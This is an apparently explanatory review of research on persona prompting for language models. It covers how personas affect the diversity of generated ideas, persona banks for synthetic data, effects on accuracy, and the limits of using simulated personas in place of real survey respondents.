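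To make ideas within a session less alike, Deng and colleagues had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expand them. Across 83 sessions per condition, the model produced 240 combinations with ordinary personas and this revision step, and 152 with the revision step alone. People produced 196. Part of the gain came from asking for all ten ideas at once, since revision helped less when the model gave them one at a time. Following the same steps did not improve people's results.

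Without personas, ten first ideas from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. With this model, ordinary personas lost their lead over entrepreneurs on first ideas, though they kept a smaller lead overall. These counts measure breadth, not whether anyone would want the products.

In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) used 32 personality profiles, one for every combination of high and low on five traits. They divided the variety of a model's answers by the variety of people's answers to the same task, so a score of 1 means equal variety. The profiles raised GPT-5.4's score on smartphone slogans from 0.18 to 0.93. They helped in eight of nine combinations of model and task, all except GPT-5.4 listing unusual uses for objects.

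Those scores rely on embeddings, which can exaggerate the gap between models and people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.31 on unusual uses by embedding distance, but 0.72 when Azad and Baten checked whether two answers named the same use. Deng and colleagues illustrate the cause with an embedding model that gave a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope a similarity of 0.71 because a language model had described both in the same terms. Two people's nearly identical suggestions to eat more fruit scored 0.37.

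### Choosing a set of personas

If variety comes from the set of personas, we need a way to choose which ones to include. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, compare two goals. In a space-filling set, the personas are chosen so that nearly every persona in the larger pool resembles one of them. In a frontier-seeking set, they are chosen from towards the edges of the pool, so that even the two most similar are as far apart as possible.

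Software can select existing personas or generate new ones for either goal. Moon and colleagues selected from a pool of 997. To fill the embedding space with new personas, they had a model write candidates and balanced them across regions of the space. To push the frontier outwards, they had the model repeatedly rewrite the most isolated personas, telling it how far each version was from the others.

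They then gave Gemma 4 31B sets of five personas and asked it for unusual uses of seven everyday objects. The last column shows how large a region the answers spanned in embedding space, after rescaling each direction by how much it normally varies.

| Personas | Share of the pool represented | Distance between the closest two | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.42 |
| Five at random | 59% | 13.7 | 1.54 |
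| Space-filling, selected | 90% | 10.5 | 1.50 |
| Frontier-seeking, selected | 0.5% | 21.0 | 1.96 |
| Frontier-seeking, generated | 0.2% | 24.4 | 2.53 |

The set that represented 90% of the pool produced no wider a range of ideas than five random personas did. A product team should therefore use a different set when it wants unusual ideas than when it wants to represent typical customers. Frontier-seeking selection beat space-filling selection in all six matched comparisons, both on this task and on open-ended chat requests. Still, the distance between personas only loosely predicts the distance between answers. Across 14 sets on the object task, the correlation was 0.40 (90% interval −0.19 to 0.78).

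On the chat requests, random personas raised the Vendi score from 1.39 to 2.17, and generated frontier personas raised it to 2.81. Random personas therefore provided more than half of the total gain. On a test that requires naming ten unrelated words, random personas had no effect.

Adding personas can make outputs more varied in meaning but less varied in wording. *DALDALL* (2026), which uses personas to rewrite legal search queries, compared sets of three, five, seven and ten personas. The meanings became considerably more varied between three and five personas, but the wording overlapped more as the set grew, and no size was best on both.

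### Whether the description matters

Any extra text might shift a model's output, whatever the text describes, and a control by Moon and colleagues partly supports this. A persona made of gibberish gave a spread of 3.14, compared with 2.53 for their best personas. However, only 69% of its answers were valid, compared with 98.5% for the best personas, so much of the extra spread may have come from invalid answers.

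A plain prompt encouraging creativity did better than either, with a spread of 5.15 and 97% valid answers. Adding the generated personas to it raised the spread to 6.11, but the answers' usefulness was 3.4, compared with 4.3 for the original request. By ordinary embedding distance, however, the creative prompt's answers were slightly closer together than those from the original request. For three of the objects, people's answers looked less varied than the model's by ordinary distance but more varied by the rescaled measure, so neither measure is a safe basis for ranking the methods.

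Other experiments suggest that running a model repeatedly can produce some of the gains people credit to personas. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), agents built on language models evaluate a system and report what they find. With varied personas, the number of discoveries grew in proportion to the number of sessions raised to the power 0.69, so doubling the sessions would add 61% more discoveries. With 32 identical agents and no personas, the power was 0.67, and doubling would add 59%. Detailed personas raised the number of insights per session from 8.6 to 13.2, but a panel that repeated one agent eight times produced almost as many (12.8).

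*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) gave groups of agents a shared task and found that a group's success did not detectably depend on which personas its agents had or how different those personas were. The paper suggests that each agent needs only some marker to set it apart. Through training, *Forty Shades of Blue* got varied answers from bare role numbers. A number probably gives a model without this training little to act on, so persona descriptions remain the practical choice for someone who can only write prompts.

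### Personas written by a collapsed model

Developers who need hundreds of personas usually have a language model write them, and the model's habits then limit the set. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, found that a simple request for diverse personas typically gave a population clustered around stereotypes. Their remedy is a program that decides what kinds of people to include before a model describes them:

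1. A user supplies a short scenario, such as customers of food delivery apps in London. A model turns it into two or three dimensions on which people differ, such as budget, and a set of survey questions.
2. In the first stage, the generator places each persona somewhere along every dimension and writes a short description of it. The model writes these descriptions in sequence, so each takes account of earlier ones.
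3. In the second stage, the model expands all the descriptions separately and at the same time.
4. Each persona answers the survey, and six measures score how well the answers fill the space of possible responses.
5. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the best versions, improves the generator. It ran for 500 rounds, with Gemini 2.5 Pro making the changes.

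The search changed the program that generates personas, so the resulting program works for new scenarios. Many of the best versions set the personas' positions with evenly spread numbers computed outside the model. Like the random choices in *Gacha Decoding*, this keeps the model's preferences from skewing the set. These versions also replaced childhood memories with beliefs and everyday rules for making decisions.

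On ten questionnaires kept out of the search, 25 personas from the best generator covered 82% of the response space. The best of the four comparison methods covered 73%. The four methods were a collection based on US census-style statistics, a generator that invents formative memories, a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the same purpose, and personas consisting only of a name. The evolved personas also covered 63% of the range of real people's answers to a personality test, more than any other method but well below the 91% that a separate sample of people covered.

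In a more practical test, the personas reacted to two product plans, a meal service at $140 a week and an assistant for moving to London. Another model collected the problems they raised, such as fridges in shared flats that are too small for a week of meals, or visa dates that clash with school enrolment. For the moving assistant, the evolved personas found 79% of the problems that any method found, compared with 74% for Claude's program and 54% for the US collection. For the meal service, their lead over Claude's program was within the margin of error (77% against 74%). The percentages leave out problems that every method missed.

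Paglieri and colleagues' search for a persona generator took about three days and 25 million calls to a 27-billion-parameter model, but the finished generator needs little computation to produce a new set of personas. They also got broad coverage when they ran it with two other models.

### Persona banks: content and style

Persona banks are large collections of persona descriptions, mostly used to generate training data. Later banks followed the approach of Persona Hub, which Tao Ge and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a claimed billion personas, each usually a sentence or two long. The idea was that a model would write different mathematics problems for a nurse, a pilot and a farmer.

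Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, found smaller benefits than this suggests. Instructions that models wrote from Persona Hub personas were less varied in wording than instructions written by people. In a second test, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 answered 100 creative prompts with a full persona, with only its first clause ("a PR manager"), or with none. Personas made DeepSeek's wording somewhat more varied, but the short versions worked as well as the full ones. Asking for shorter answers without a persona reduced repetition by about the same amount. The answers under full and short personas were also more alike when the prompt was long, which suggests that a persona's details affect the answer less when the request is already detailed.

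Personas can change content, though. *LLMpedia* (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles on the same subjects under different personas. With GPT-5 mini, the section headings of two personas' articles overlapped by only 2–6%, but this may overstate the effect, since two runs with the same persona would also differ. The choice of people is firmer evidence. Articles written under a left-leaning persona featured more progressive figures, while those written under a conservative persona featured more established institutional figures. The frequencies of small words such as "the" and "of" barely changed, so the models' writing habits stayed the same. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that generated personas broadened what simulated users talked about, but personality descriptions alone may not have been enough to change how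 they spoke.

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) deliberately varies style. Its bank holds 743,010 personas, each with a background, a sample message and explicit typing habits such as capitalisation, typos and emoji. When the generating models chose jobs freely, Swiss personas tended to be watchmakers or software engineers, so the researchers drew occupations from a fixed list without regard to country. They then had models rewrite existing user messages in the personas' voices, keeping each request the same, and produced 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

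On 800 messages, a judge model compared a new persona format of about 280 words with Persona Hub's short format and with no persona. Rewrites adopted the persona's style 69% of the time with the new format, 5.5% with Persona Hub's and 3.1% with no persona. They kept the original request 96.1% of the time with the new format and 99.8% with the other two. The rewriting made artificial messages more varied in style but real users' messages somewhat less varied, and it used emoji more often than real people do.

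The style of a question alone can affect how well a model answers it. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite test questions in the voices of 1,200 personas and kept only versions that still contained the information needed for the answer. Most of these styles lowered the scores of the models being tested.

### Effects on accuracy

In *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on 27 tasks, telling a model to answer as an expert usually raised performance or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details in the persona, however, lowered scores by almost 30 percentage points in some cases. This is a risk for idea generation, where random personas are useful because they have little to do with the task. On several tasks in *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), a teacher, sceptic or logician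 persona beat the matching specialist, and the best role often changed with the model.

Tests in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) show how unpredictable the effect can be. The table gives the accuracy of two small reasoning models with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a role-playing prompt.

| Test | Qwen 7B, ordinary | Qwen 7B, role | Llama 8B, ordinary | Llama 8B, role |
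|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 62.5% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 74.4% |
| Opinion surveys | 32.6% | 41.7% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Common sense | 63.1% | 55.1% | 67.2% | 67.3% |
| School mathematics | 80.5% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 77.3% |

On ambiguous questions, the role raised one model's score by 11 points and lowered the other's by 6.5. Of the researchers' six tests, the role helped both models only on the opinion surveys and on a cultural reasoning test not shown in the table, where it added about two points. These are the two tests where the right answer depends on whose perspective the question is about.

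Wang and colleagues' own method has a model reason from several roles' perspectives within one line of reasoning. When the model is about to stop thinking, the software inserts a sentence telling it to continue from another role's perspective, choosing roles likely to disagree. The number of distinct opinions rose quickly up to three roles and more slowly after that. The researchers fine-tuned models on 2,700 three-role examples that the models had written, then trained them with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and varied reasoning.

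Qwen 7B's accuracy rose to 94.5% on the ambiguous questions and 49.1% on the opinion surveys. Fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO produced most of this gain, together reaching 94.3% and 47.2%. Adding the reward for variety lowered Qwen 7B's accuracy on common sense by 2.5 points but raised Llama 8B's accuracy on all six tests.

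## Personas as stand-ins for real people

Some researchers and companies use personas as simulated respondents, whose answers should match those of real people, while a persona used to generate ideas only has to prompt new ones. More diverse answers can match a population less closely. Suppose 90% of a town's residents support a new tram line and 10% oppose it. A simulated town that splits 50–50 is more diverse, with an effective number of two views against 1.4 in the real town, but it understates support by 40 percentage points.

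### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed using a language model in place of survey respondents, which they called silicon sampling. Web text does not reflect the mix of people in a country, so they took that mix from a real survey and used the model only for the answers:

share giving an answer = sum over backgrounds of (share of people with that background) × (probability of the answer, given that background)

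The researchers used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters, they wrote a first-person backstory with details such as age, race, ideology, party and church attendance. They then recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name.

| Election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Same vote as the matching person |
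|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it could not have learned the result of the 2020 US presidential election. But the backstories in its prompts included each person's party and ideology, which made their votes easier to predict. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 53–62% of people who leaned towards neither party, where random guessing would match about half. Argyle and colleagues did not expect GPT-3 to match individuals, and one use they proposed was testing question wording before recruiting people.

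### Whether tuned models can still take different viewpoints

Most simulations now use post-trained models, which may have lost some of a base model's range of voices. Hamilton (2024) looked for this loss in three successive models descended from GPT-3 in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*. OpenAI trained the first only to follow instructions, added reinforcement learning from human feedback for the second, and trained the third, GPT-3.5 Turbo, further for conversation. Hamilton collected 4,374 stories, one for every combination of model, prompt wording, story type, audience and four traits of the supposed author (education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation).

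A program then grouped stories with similar vocabulary. It found no clear group for most stories from the two earlier models, but sorted GPT-3.5 Turbo's into many recognisable ones. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred whichever author the prompt described. The evidence is suggestive but limited, since it comes from the grouping program and from reading samples, with no stories by real people for comparison. Rambling stories are also harder to group, so the older models may look more varied partly because they wrote less coherently.

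Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared simulated populations with real people. They asked open models with 7 billion weights which colour they associate with each of 199 words. Every simulated person answered twice, which separates lasting differences between people from noise. If one person picks gold for "fame" both times and another picks red both times, the two associate the word differently, whereas if everyone switches between gold and red, the answers vary without any lasting difference between people.

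Real people scored 15.8 on a measure of these lasting differences, and every model scored lower. Models with preference tuning or reinforcement learning generally scored no higher than their counterparts without it, and often scored lower. In a second test, about which animals or politicians are most alike, simulated people disagreed with each other at least as often as real people did, but they rarely formed groups with consistent views of their own.

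Demographic personas also added less variety than an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, even with its words scrambled. As with Moon and colleagues' gibberish persona, much of the added variety may be noise. These models are all small and old, but larger, newer ones show a related problem.

### Groups without internal differences

A simulation can get a group's average right and still remove the disagreement inside the group. Suppose half the nurses in a survey rate a policy 3 out of 10 and the other half rate it 9. If every simulated nurse rates it 6, the average is right, but no real nurse gave that rating.

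In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini answer 15 attitude questions. The persona details explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5 mini's. Most of the variation among real people is therefore between people with similar personas, and the models leave most of it out. Asking the same persona repeatedly does not restore it, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation that personas left unexplained in people.

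Some human variation is noise, since people answer the same question differently on different days. Even if noise made up half of that variation, the persona would explain only about 38% of the rest, still far below the models' figures.

The models' answers also depended on fewer persona details than people's did. Personal values accounted for about a third of the persona's effect on people's answers, more than half of its effect on Gemini's, and about 70% of its effect on GPT-5 mini's. A model told that someone values tradition may base its answer to a question about immigration largely on that one fact, though people who value tradition disagree about immigration.

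A stronger model still produced answers that varied too little. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the demographic details of 2,012 people in Singapore and asked it 27 questions about immigration and ethics. Its averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate error, but its answers kept only 23–24% of the spread in people's answers. On eight questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. For example, people rated benefits fraud 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, while the simulated respondents all rated it 1. Simulated answers about homosexuality kept about two thirds of the spread, so the answers lost the most spread on questions with one socially respectable answer.

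Flattening matters most for groups that others tend to stereotype. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 typically covered about three of five possible positions.

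They also found that models can answer more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members, which they call misportrayal. They compared the models' answers with those of participants who belonged to a group and of others who answered as they imagined a member would. On what life is like with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration in that role, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. A likely reason is that web authors rarely state their identity, so text that names a group is often written by outsiders. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

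Two remedies helped only partly. Giving the model a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "Black man" often moved its answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made it produce nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's answers did.

### Matching people or matching proportions

The tram example also shows why accuracy about individuals can conflict with accuracy about a population. If nothing in the personas indicates who opposes the line, a model that always answers "support" matches 90% of residents, but its simulated town has no opponents. A model that answers "support" at random 90% of the time gets the proportions right but matches only 82% of residents on average (0.9² + 0.1²). Choosing a prompt by how well it predicts individuals would therefore favour one that leaves out the minority.

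*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports this conflict in a small test of six prompts and three models on two questions with 340 respondents. It recommends checking individual agreement and overall proportions separately, using answers that were not used to choose the prompt.

A simulation can match the real proportions on every question and still produce unrealistic respondents. Suppose half of all voters want both lower taxes and lower spending, and the other half want neither. A simulation in which half want only lower taxes and half want only lower spending reproduces the 50% on each question, but none of its voters matches a real one. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measures how far each real person's full set of answers is from the nearest simulated set. On two US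 surveys, all six models left real respondents without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a program that drew each answer from the real proportions without regard to the other answers.

### How the request changes the sample

Researchers usually simulate respondents one at a time, in separate runs. Requesting many at once saves computation, and some applied studies request fifty. But list prompting discourages repetition, which is useful for café names but a problem here, because 18 of 20 simulated residents in the tram example should give the same answer. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) varies the number of respondents per request while keeping the profiles and questions fixed, and warns that sharing a request can distort relationships in the data, such as the link between income and an opinion.

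Asking one simulated person several questions in a single request is safer than simulating several people in one request. Lam and colleagues compared asking a simulated person all the questions at once with asking them in separate requests. The single request took 3 seconds instead of 20, cost half as much, and was about as accurate or slightly more so. Both methods lost the same large share of the variation found among real people.

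Similar limits appear with open-ended questions in market research. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) asked six models for word associations and sentence completions about five US cities, using five prompts and five temperatures, and compared the results with answers from 173 students. The broad topics overlapped substantially, but the answers differed in style and in how their variety arose. A company could therefore use the models to learn what people associate with Nashville, but could not safely use them to estimate how many people hold each association. The students all came from one university, so the comparison does not show that the models' answers resemble those of tourists in general.

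### Who is in the set

The mix of personas can bias the result even if the model answers perfectly for each one. Suppose 80% of people under 40 support a tram line and 40% of older people do. If 40% of residents are under 40, overall support is 56%. A persona set in which 70% are under 40 would give 68%.

Ready-made persona banks are also unbalanced. The personas in Doan and colleagues' bank are younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than the general population, and many are students or technology workers. Only 8% have low digital fluency. About 3.5% are from India, which has about 18% of the world's people.

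Weighting each group of personas by its real share of the population, as in Argyle and colleagues' formula, corrects the bias that comes from having too many or too few personas in a group. It cannot correct wrong answers within a group. If all the older personas in a bank are retired engineers, for example, giving them more weight makes the results worse.

Paglieri and colleagues propose covering the whole range of views first and then resampling the personas to match any target population. The resampling works only if someone knows how common each view is in that population. A census gives the share of residents over 40, but finding the share who oppose a new tram line requires a survey.

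### Where simulation is useful

The best argument for simulated respondents is that one of them can predict a group's typical answer better than one real person can. In Suchecki and Florès's data, Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the typical answer for a given profile, while the answers of real people with those profiles had a correlation of 0.44. The model lacks individual people's idiosyncrasies, which is an advantage when estimating the typical answer. But if real people's departures from the typical answer are independent, the average of three people with the same profile would have a correlation of about 0.65, higher than Gemini's. Averaging more simulated answers helps little, because the model's errors are largely the same each time.

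A model can also rank options correctly when its percentages are wrong, for example if it overstates interest in two products by ten points each. Maier and colleagues (2025) had a model answer 57 surveys about personal-care products in free text, then converted the text into ratings. The ratings reproduced the ranking of products by purchase intent about 90% as well as a repeat survey of people would. But *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a laptop study in which GPT-3.5 underestimated what people would pay for extra storage and memory, giving 64–90% of the human figures.

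*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that models can predict the average effects of experiments, and finds that the strongest models improve substantially when they receive real answers from the same survey. This supports using simulation to supplement a small human sample. Checking one model against another is a poor substitute for checking it against human data, because both models can make the same error.

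The evidence therefore supports using simulated respondents to test a questionnaire, to compare broad groups or product ideas before a proper study, and to look for objections that a team has overlooked. When looking for objections, a complaint about small fridges only has to come up, so it does not matter whether 2% or 20% of the personas make it. But using a simulated pilot to decide which answer options to remove could cut views that real people hold. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found that, on questions where people can tick several answers, simulated respondents never chose some of the options.

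The evidence does not support using personas to estimate percentages in place of a survey, predict what a particular customer will say, or describe disagreement within a group. Across 19 studies that built "digital twins" from detailed data on real individuals, the correlation between a twin's answers and those of the person it was modeled on averaged only about 0.2. Wang and colleagues consider simulation easier to justify when it supplements human participants or spares them distressing material. They object most strongly to using it to study what it is like to belong to a group, where the researcher wants members' own accounts.
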